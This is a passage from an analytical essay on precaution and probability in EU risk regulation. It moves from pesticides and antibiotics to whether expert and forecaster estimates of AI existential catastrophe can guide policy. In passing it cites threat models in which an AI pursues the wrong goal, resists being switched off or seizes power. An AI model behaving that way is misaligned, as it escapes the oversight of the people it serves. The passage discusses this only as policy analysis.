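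An official who uses the top of the range shows the same caution as people who prefer the known odds in Ellsberg's urn. The last two rules assign the burden of proof, and EU law partly settles which one applies. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product already on sale is dangerous, but producers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that theirs are safe. Officials may extend this burden to other producers case by case. With the same range of 1 to 10%, officials could keep a new pesticide off the market but leave an existing household product on sale.

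Each rule also gives somebody a reason to exaggerate the experts' uncertainty. If officials use the upper limit of the range, a campaigner can get a product restricted by persuading the panel to raise that limit. If they restrict a product only when the whole range is above 4.8%, a manufacturer can avoid a restriction by persuading the panel to reduce the lower limit. People can therefore use the same uncertainty to argue for or against a restriction, depending on who has the burden of proof.

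Officials can reduce the problem by telling experts in advance which probability would change the decision. If they know the threshold is 4.8%, they can ask whether the probability is above or below it, and "less than 3%" would be enough. Benford and colleagues encourage this but accept that officials often can't name a threshold beforehand, because it depends on costs and benefits that vary from case to case. They suggest experts could instead give results for several levels of certainty and let officials choose later.

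Officials should also find out how much caution scientists have already built into a range. The Commission distinguishes this caution, which can come from safety factors, for example, from the precaution that officials may add. Suppose the experts' best estimate of the top of the range was 4%, and they raised it to 10% to be safe. An official who then uses the top of the range applies caution twice. At 4%, the product would have passed with an expected value of +1.6.

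In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim recommends starting from the minimum result society needs and choosing the option that will meet it even if the estimates are badly wrong. In the example, an official who needs an expected result of at least 0 should restrict the new pesticide, because restricting it meets that requirement whatever the probability of harm. But if an existing pesticide has stopped working and society needs an expected result of at least 5, restricting the new one is sure to fail, whereas allowing it will succeed if the probability of harm is below about 2.4%.

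Ben-Haim is right that the best choice under great uncertainty can depend on whether the present situation is tolerable. He also gives evidence, from foraging animals and financial markets, that strategies chosen for robustness are often good bets. But the official has to decide how large an error to guard against. The new pesticide meets the requirement only if the probability of harm is in the lowest part of the experts' range, so the official would want to know how much weight the experts give that part.

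### Whether precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known objection to acting without probabilities. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he considers a strong form of the principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because in the cases that matter every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, and so the principle forbids the same regulation it requires.

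A rule against any possible serious harm would forbid both allowing and banning nitrites in cured meat. Nitrites can form compounds that may cause cancer, but they also hold back the bacteria that cause botulism, a rare and often severe form of food poisoning. Maximin has a related problem because it ignores how likely each result is. If the worst result of restricting the product in the earlier example were −250 instead of 0, maximin would require the official to allow the product, even if that result had a one-in-a-billion chance and harm from the product were quite likely.

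Sunstein's objection does not apply to every form of the principle. In a shorter version of his argument, the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he notes that the weak form covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992, for example, governments agreed that where such threats exist, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out only one excuse for inaction. The objection is also largely inapplicable to EU law, because officials must compare the consequences of acting and not acting.

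Philosophers who want the principle to do more have tried to repair it. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), restricts it to cases that meet conditions he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. An official should follow maximin only if:

- reliable probabilities are unavailable;
- the official cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable results;
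- the possible results under consideration are realistic.

These conditions remove many of maximin's odd results. They exclude the case where an official gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 1, because a loss of 1 is not unacceptable. They also exclude worst cases that somebody has merely imagined. But an official still has to judge which threats are realistic, and it is unclear whether "1% to 10%" counts as a reliable probability. If it does, the principle doesn't apply; otherwise, an official who follows the principle has to ignore information that could have changed the decision.

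In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel instead restructures the principle as a rule with three adjustable parts: how strong the evidence must be, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Under his consistency requirement, officials may use a version of the rule only if it does not also count against the precaution it recommends. If several precautions pass this test, officials should choose the least costly one, a requirement Steel calls efficiency.

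Under one version of Steel's principle, officials act whenever scientists know of a plausible way in which something could kill people. This version can't justify a ban on nitrites, because a ban could also kill people, through botulism. It might justify a lower limit on nitrites that still prevents botulism, so the principle can guide officials. It helps less when no such compromise exists and every option meets the same standard of evidence. Officials would then have to raise the standard until only one of the harms met it, which amounts to asking which harm has better evidence and is probably more likely.

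The British philosopher Rupert Read goes furthest in doing without probabilities. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he argues that officials do not need detailed models when the possible gain is fairly small and the possible harm has no clear limit. He thinks being unable to calculate the harm makes action more urgent, because the harm could be even worse than people suppose. He answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis by saying that officials must consider it "in the round". For example, never leaving the house for fear of traffic isn't cautious, because a life without exercise is dangerous too.

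An official who uses expected value can accept part of Read's argument. Suppose the product, if harmful, has a 90% chance of causing damage of 50 and a 10% chance of causing damage of 10,000. The average damage is 1,045, so the official should allow the product only if the probability of harm is below about 0.9%. The experts' estimates, which range from 1 to 10%, are all above that. Uncertainty about how bad a harm could be can therefore justify precaution without a special rule, but only if the official can assign a probability to the worst case.

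Read also limits his argument to real possibilities, not merely logical ones. Gardiner, Steel and the judges in the Pfizer case make similar distinctions, which suggests that no workable form of precaution can avoid a judgement of plausibility. An official may reasonably judge a harm plausible without estimating its probability, because scientists know how it could happen or have seen it in animals. But this only settles which harms to consider. When every option could plausibly cause harm, the official also has to compare the harms, and even a rough probability range helps.

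### Irreversible harm and time to learn

Some of the best arguments for precaution come from expected value theory. Two 1974 economics papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, are about decisions that nobody can undo, such as building on unspoilt land. A developer who waits can still build later, but the landscape can't be restored after building. If people may learn something important in the meantime, keeping the option open has a value that a simple comparison of building and not building leaves out.

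Suppose the product in the example has a 4% probability of being harmful. Allowing it has an expected value of 1.6, so an official who had to choose once and for all should allow it. If the official could find out immediately whether it was harmful, they would allow it 96% of the time, for a gain of 10, and otherwise restrict it. The average result would be 9.6, so finding out would be worth up to 8, which economists call the value of information.

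Getting information usually takes time, however. Suppose a test takes a year and the delay reduces the benefit of a harmless product from 10 to 9. The table compares the expected values, ignoring the cost of testing. The fallible test detects 80% of harmful products and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Probability of harm | Allow now | Restrict permanently | Restrict for a year, perfect test | Restrict for a year, fallible test |
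|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 0 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| 4% | 1.6 | 0 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| 10% | −11 | 0 | 8.1 | 3.3 |

With a perfect test, waiting is the best choice at every probability in the experts' range, so the official no longer needs a rule for handling the range. Waiting is better than allowing the product now if the probability of harm is above about 0.5%, far below the original threshold of 4.8%. With the fallible test, this figure rises to about 1.2%.

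These results depend on the harm being irreversible. Suppose instead that officials could test the product while it was on sale and, if it was harmful, withdraw it after a year, when it had caused damage of only 10. At a 4% probability of harm, allowing and monitoring the product would have an expected value of 9.2, compared with 8.6 for waiting for the perfect test. Allowing it first would be better as long as the probability of harm was below about 9%.

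Antibiotic resistance is much closer to the irreversible case. The judges in the Pfizer case called it "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", and the Council described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. Article 7 fits this reasoning because it allows provisional restrictions while scientists gather more information. An official who thinks in expected values and one who follows the precautionary principle may therefore make the same decision.

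A temporary restriction achieves little if nobody does the research. The Commission wants the measures to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, and it says tight budgets should not excuse long delays. The manufacturer is often a sensible choice, since a company has a strong reason to test a product it cannot sell untested. But tests usually reveal only the harms they are designed to detect, so a clean result should reassure officials less when the product is very novel.

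Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the product is a vaccine and an epidemic is spreading, waiting a year might reduce its benefit from 10 to 1. At a 4% probability of harm, waiting for even a perfect test would then have an expected value of about 1, compared with 1.6 for allowing the vaccine now. The test could not help people who died during the wait. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to keep options open, but restricting a product does not always do that.

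### Whether asking for numbers delays protection

Critics of quantification also argue, on practical grounds, that if officials expect a probability before they act, people will remain exposed while experts work one out. Companies can then delay a restriction further by disputing the figure or calling for more data.

The virginiamycin case partly supports the precautionary critics, because a demand for numbers could have delayed protection. The scientific committee asked for quantitative evidence in July 1998 and advised against a ban. If the Council had followed this advice, virginiamycin would have stayed in animal feed until somebody measured how much resistance was spreading to people. But the Council was free to act without that evidence, and it imposed the ban five months later. In 1999 the courts refused to suspend the ban while the companies' lawsuits continued.

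The committee had also asked for measurements, which might have taken years, whereas EFSA now wants a subjective probability, which requires only some relevant evidence. The committee already had the Danish studies, so it could have given a wide range for the probability that continued use of virginiamycin would make an important human medicine less effective within, say, twenty years. It concluded instead that virginiamycin posed no "immediate risk" in Denmark. The Council was worried about long-term effects across the whole EU, so a clearer question might have helped it as much as a number.

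Benford and colleagues answer the complaint about time by noting that experts can adapt the analysis to a deadline of months, days or even hours. They add that stating uncertainty matters more in an emergency, because experts with little time are less certain. EFSA also lets experts leave an uncertainty unquantified, as they did with melamine, so an official never has to wait for a number before taking precautions.

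EFSA's more important answer, given during its consultation, is that officials need to know how uncertain the science is in order to judge when precaution is due. In the product example, an official told only that there is "some uncertainty" can't know whether the probability of harm is nearer 0.1% or 10%. At 0.1%, allowing the product immediately is better than waiting a year for a perfect test, but at 10% it is much worse. This is a good reason to estimate a rough range, but not to spend a long time refining it. If waiting is the best choice at every probability from 1% to 10%, narrowing the range to between 3% and 6% would not change the decision. Benford and colleagues accept that decision-makers should have the final say on when an analysis is good enough.

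The virginiamycin case is a single example from twenty years before EFSA's guidance. A better test of the charge would compare how long officials took to act on similar warnings before and after 2018, but nobody appears to have published one. Delays also happen without a demand for subjective probabilities. In the asbestos case from "Late lessons", more than a century passed between the British inspectors' warning and the EU-wide ban, and for most of that time no regulator was asking experts for probabilities.

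## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can guide policy

An official can check a panel's figure for a pesticide against animal tests and the record of similar products before relying on it. There is no such record for an existential catastrophe, the outcome of advanced AI that worries people most, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People still give probabilities for it, and some want governments to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

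### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count how often an event occurred in similar past cases, called a reference class. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of other drivers in the same city. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to judge whether developers will build an AI far more intelligent than people, or lose control of it. They admit that AI differs from car insurance only in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

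A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. No asteroid has destroyed civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. There is no such theory of technological progress or government. Some researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it would not help anyone estimate the chance of losing control of the AI.

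That leaves subjective probability, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't object in principle to giving a probability for a unique event, and they don't mind companies or academics using such forecasts. They can therefore accept EFSA's claim that an expert can state a probability for any well-defined question, but they deny that officials should rely on a probability of AI catastrophe.

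Their reason is partly political. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Suppose a government forbids companies to release AI models that anyone can download and adapt. The companies and their users could fairly ask for a reason, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% would not be enough unless the forecaster could explain it. EFSA would agree with much of this, because it requires its experts to record their evidence and reasoning. A survey that collects numbers from hundreds of researchers without their reasons would not meet its standard for eliciting judgements.

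### What a track record can show

A forecaster who cannot explain a probability might still point to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could help here. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and those probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They forecast different sets of events, and an examiner marks them with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

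The second forecaster does worse only on the 1% of events whose true probability is below 1%, and only slightly worse on those. Averaged over all events, the gap comes to about ε²/4, where ε is the 1% floor, or 0.000025. Luck matters far more, because the score for a single event has a variance of about 0.1. The effect of luck on an average of N scores shrinks to the size of the gap only when:

√(0.1 / N) ≈ 0.000025, so N ≈ 160 million

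Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that 95% confidence would require around a hundred million forecasts, or around a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

This conclusion is too strong, because 99 in every 100 of the test's questions do not help distinguish the two forecasters. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If those questions were all about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, since the second forecaster would expect ten of the events and only about five would happen. Even fewer questions would expose a forecaster who gave 1% to one-in-a-million events. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 such events happened.

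Nobody has 300 settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe. A forecaster who correctly gives 1% to a long list of bank failures and coups may still be badly wrong about AI. The obstacle is the lack of comparable events, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already identified. The scoring arithmetic adds little to their point.

They also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so it seems safer to report the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or 3%. The score rewards them for reporting the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the middle value. This would mislead a reader who took it for the forecaster's typical view, but it is the right figure for an official who weighs harms by their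 probability, because the forecaster's beliefs imply a 1% chance of the event.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to forecast such risks carefully was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on these risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The 169 participants forecast dangers from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and could earn money by persuading one another.

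In a forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave figures too small to see on the organisers' chart. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the tournament as the best exercise of its kind, but when they read the participants' written reasons, they found the same sort of speculation that anyone might offer in casual conversation.

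The organisers also tested how much the wording of a question affects the answer, as the blogger titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. When they asked college graduates for a percentage, the median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up with similar respondents, they first mentioned some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to complete "1 in X". The median for the same event fell to 1 in 30 million. In a world of 8 billion people, the first answer implies 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. Experts with firmer views might be harder to shift.

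By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% probability. A single cause, faster progress than people expected, could explain all four misses, so they count for less than four independent mistakes would.

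Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, though the median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. Accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to people's views on the long-term risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from another survey, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later.

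These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records, but undermine their view that anyone who trusted the tournament's figures should prefer those of the superforecasters, who are trained to avoid bias. The superforecasters were the less accurate group on AI progress.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys have asked different respondents about different outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, reading each other's anonymous reasons and revising their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports what its standing panel of experts thought in May and June 2026. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. For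 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Who answered | What would have to happen | By when | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Kauk) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| 241 AI models, 2026 (Kauk) | The same | No date | 10% (median) |
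| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow to 2030, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| 272 experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI's "dangerous capabilities" | 2030 | 21.5% without new precautions (mean) |

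Respondents disagreed far more than the typical answers suggest. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the AI researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The safety leaders' estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and because they had come to a summit about existential risk, few people who think the danger trivial were there to answer. A reader who commented on that survey compared it with the 2022 tournament, where the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero.

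The two expert panels are also hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Its median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and at most a 25% chance by 2031. Yet in Saeri and colleagues' study, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, defined by a much higher death toll, at 21.5% from one of 24 risks alone and at more than 10% from each of 17 others. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The panels do not strictly contradict each other, because the risks overlap and Saeri's experts could also count intangible harms such as damage to democracy. But an official who read only one of the studies would get a very different impression depending on which one it was.

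Agreement among the AI models is no more reassuring. Ninety per cent of them gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the newer models agreed more closely than the older ones. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, since 18% of their explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that published medians would anchor later forecasts, and that the range might narrow without new evidence. An official who gets "about 10%" from several AI models may be getting the same old survey results each time.

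Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that many researchers did not respond to the survey from which Kauk took the question. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. Even if every researcher had responded, the survey would show only what researchers think, and their answers would still range from 0% to 70%.

### Replies to the sceptics

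Defenders of forecasting begin with EFSA's argument against expressing probabilities in words. Everyone in this debate makes claims about the future, and a claim without a number is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" without defining "negligible". Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That implies a limit for optimism of around 0.015%, or one in 7,000, which a reader could not have guessed from "negligible".

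Stating probabilities as numbers also exposes contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped somebody shut down a national power grid. If the sceptic gives that attack a 1% chance, their present estimate should be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000. They have to change one of the three numbers, and deciding which one will probably teach them something. Asking people what would change their minds tells officials which warning signs to watch for. Repeated surveys can then show whether opinion is moving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its panel has answered questions about how AI will affect society by 2040 twice, in 2025 and 2026.

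The essayist Scott Alexander has argued that people can give probabilities to unique events, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree. In titotal's summary, Alexander also argues that a rough guess is usually better than "I don't know". Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten people and less than a trillion. titotal accepts this but says the example is unusually easy, because everyone knows roughly how big the largest countries are, which limits how wrong a guess can be. The probability of extinction has no comparable lower limit, so a guess of 1% could be a million times too high.

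Modesty can make this error worse. The scientific estimate for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years is about one in 14,000, according to titotal. A person who knows little about supervolcanoes might give 5%, thinking that anything lower would be overconfident. Someone who knows little about a subject should instead give a wide range, which should often include very small numbers.

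The most damaging reply, from a reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this later. The claim could still be right, because it is possible to know whether a measure raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. Removing a guard rail makes a road more dangerous even if nobody has counted the accidents. But any argument about whether restricting AI raises or lowers the risk concerns the same unprecedented event, so it has to rely on the same three methods of justification that failed for the size of the risk.

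The same reader agrees that governments should choose policies that would help if the risk were negligible, but asks whether those policies should also help if the risk is high. Suppose a measure would cut by a tenth the risk of a disaster that kills 800 million people. If the risk is 1%, the measure saves 800,000 lives on average, and if it is one in a million, it saves 80. A cheap measure may be worth taking in both cases, but an official who considers only the lower risk will not find out whether a costly one is needed.

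### Is "AI catastrophe" a well-defined question?

EFSA's first test is whether some conceivable observation would settle the question to everyone's satisfaction. Human extinction passes, even though no forecaster would survive to observe it. The death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years also passes, because survivors could count the deaths.

Whether AI caused the deaths is less clear. A terrorist might use an AI model to design a virus, or a faulty AI warning system might help start a nuclear war. Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI was becoming so involved in every possible catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, while others treated non-AI dangers as separate. The two groups may have given different answers even where they agreed about the future. The question would need a rule for attributing deaths to AI, such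 as counting only those that would not have happened without it.

"Permanent disempowerment" fails the test. One of the safety leaders would not apply the term to a future in which humans as they are today had gone but human preferences, on reflection, still had a major influence. Another asked how much control most people have over their own time even now. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. The survey's median of 25% therefore combines answers to several different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a still broader definition, under which an existential risk could permanently keep civilisation from technological, moral or cultural heights it might otherwise have reached. No observation could settle whether this had happened, because people would first have to agree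 on what counts as a moral height.

A precise definition can exclude outcomes that people fear. In a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, the organisers' definition of an existential catastrophe included a fall in world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. Somebody could in principle check this, but it would not cover what many worried people would also call a catastrophe, an AI seizing power while running a booming economy and keeping some humans alive.

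A clear threshold can also be lower than it sounds. Saeri and colleagues count a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts see a one-in-four chance that the figure will reach $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. A year or two of heavy losses from AI-assisted fraud might therefore be classed as a catastrophe, as a million deaths would be.

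When a question won't be resolved in anyone's lifetime, researchers sometimes ask forecasters to predict what other forecasters will say. Researchers can score these predictions, but they answer a different question. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the institute had to revise a report because it had presented such predictions as ordinary probabilities.

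### Is there relevant evidence?

EFSA asks for a probability only when experts have some relevant evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying there is none for AI catastrophe. If there is none, EFSA's experts should, by that rule, decline to give a probability.

There is more evidence now than in 2024, but it concerns only part of the question. A catastrophe through loss of control requires that developers build very capable AI, that they fail to control it, and that the failure kills or disempowers people on a vast scale. Evidence on the first step has grown quickly, and AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. That decision is indirect evidence, though, and it bears more on possible misuse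 than on whether people would lose control of a future system.

Grey and Segerie reported in 2025 that a public database held more than 1,000 cases in which AI had caused or nearly caused harm, such as car crashes and unfair hiring. These cases show that AI systems fail in practice and that companies deploy them anyway, but researchers can't use them to calculate a probability of catastrophe. titotal illustrates the problem with terrorism, for which researchers have records of more than 13,000 attacks. If the pattern in the death tolls continued, the probability that a terrorist attack would wipe out humanity within 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But the calculation extends the pattern to death tolls millions of times larger than any in the records, and a slight departure from the pattern would change the answer a thousandfold. An estimate for AI would have even less evidence behind it,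 because AI has caused far fewer deaths and the systems that people fear most don't exist yet.

EFSA's minimum is therefore met, and its experts would have to give an official a range. A separate range for each step would be more informative than one figure for the whole. The Forecasting Research Institute has partly done this by asking experts to assume either slow or rapid progress. Their median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so their estimates depend heavily on the first step, which officials can observe as it happens. Estimates for the later steps still rest mainly on argument.

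### Which policies does an estimate assume?

The probability of AI catastrophe also depends on what governments and companies do, which most surveys don't specify. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that added the word "unimpeded" to the researchers' question about future AI advances. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend and the surveys differed in other ways, so the added word cannot explain the whole difference. But someone asked about unimpeded advances may reasonably leave the regulations they expect out of their estimate.

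Without such a word, forecasters include whatever action they foresee. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will block or limit the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing and 1% if they act, and that a forecaster is 80% sure they will act. The forecaster's overall probability is:

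0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

An official who decides that 2.8% is too low to justify action has misunderstood the figure, because the risk without action is 10%. The figure also does not show what the official most needs to know, that acting would lower the risk by nine percentage points.

Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay takes this problem further, arguing that probabilities are useless here. People can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody intervened, but they cannot do the same for AI, because AI would not exist without human activity and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them. The conclusion does not follow, since an official can compare two specific policies without knowing what would happen if nobody took any precautions.

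Saeri and colleagues come closest to such a comparison. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. With "pragmatic" measures in place, only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts therefore expect precautions to help but to leave a good deal of risk. However, the same people judged both scenarios, and their estimates of how much precautions would help are no better tested than their estimates of the risks themselves.

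### Ignorance as a reason for and against restriction

All sides in this debate accept that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe well. They draw opposite conclusions from it.

Stirling and other scholars of precaution treat ignorance as a reason for caution, and especially for reversible commitments. Narayanan and Kapoor give some similar advice. They want governments to respond faster to new evidence and to prefer policies that make sense across a range of risks, but they treat ignorance as a reason against restricting AI development. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue instead that states have a legal duty to regulate AI because the danger is uncertain.

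Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law that now reaches beyond the environment. An international tribunal on the law of the sea has held that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues think the alarm among AI experts meets the threshold that governments agreed on in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, "threats of serious or irreversible damage". They also invoke the right to life, which human rights bodies have interpreted as requiring states to deal with foreseeable threats, including some that are years away. They conclude that states must supervise AI development even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

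Two parts of this argument are weak. Druzin and colleagues say people generally agree that the risk is "non-zero", but nearly everything carries a non-zero risk. Their better evidence is an account of how an AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal and resisting being switched off. They also use surveys to show how worried experts are, but Narayanan and Kapoor would tell governments to ignore such surveys.

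They also draw on Sunstein, whose attack on the strong precautionary principle is popular with opponents of AI regulation. They point out that he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which people cannot assign probabilities. Anyone who agrees with EFSA that a person can assign at least a wide range of probabilities to any well-defined catastrophe will find that condition odd. The margin of safety would then have to depend on the top of that range.

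The two sides start from different premises about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict AI. In a footnote, they say they examine only reasons forecasts might be too high, because people use high forecasts to argue for limits on freedom. Druzin and colleagues would like to place it on developers, who create the danger and know most about it. They concede that this reversal does not yet have enough support in international law, and cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a treaty.

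If nobody knows the risk, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers may proceed if others must prove danger, but not if developers must first prove safety. Ignorance of the risk does not establish which rule is right, and there is a moral reason for each. Narayanan and Kapoor want to protect people from a state that acts on speculation. But their principle, that a state should not restrict people for reasons they could reasonably reject, does not mention the people whom developers expose to danger, who could reasonably reject that danger too. Druzin and colleagues want to protect those people, but they would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the possible harms, a standard few technologies have met. The right to life is also a reason to develop AI as well as to restrict it, since Druzin and colleagues report that UNESCO urges states to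 use AI to improve health and protect life.

Probabilities can make the burden of proof matter less, though they can't settle who should have it. Suppose a society will tolerate at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2050. If experts could defend a range of 2 to 5%, the society would have to restrict AI whichever side had the burden of proof. If they could defend 0.01 to 0.1%, it would have to allow AI. But actual estimates run from one in a million to more than one in three, so almost any limit a government might set falls inside the range, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

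## Probability and precaution in AI rules and company practice

EU law already places part of the burden of proof on AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter may proceed with a model only after determining that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

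### What the Code asks companies to estimate

Like the EU's food law, the AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Companies that follow the Code must estimate both for every systemic risk they identify. They start by writing scenarios, such as one in which criminals use a model to shut down hospital computers. They then gather evidence, which can include model tests, incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, and work out how each scenario could unfold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that these steps inform each other. For example, working through a scenario should help a company design its tests.

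The Code is much less strict than EFSA about how to express the result. A company may give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage, but it may also call the probability "unlikely" and the impact "high", or rate the whole risk as "moderate" or "critical". EFSA allows such words only with numerical definitions. For damage of 10 billion euros, "unlikely" implies an average loss of 200 million euros if it means 2%, and 2.5 billion if it means 25%.

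| Point of comparison | EFSA | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors estimate | The probability of each answer to a question agreed with officials | The probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk |
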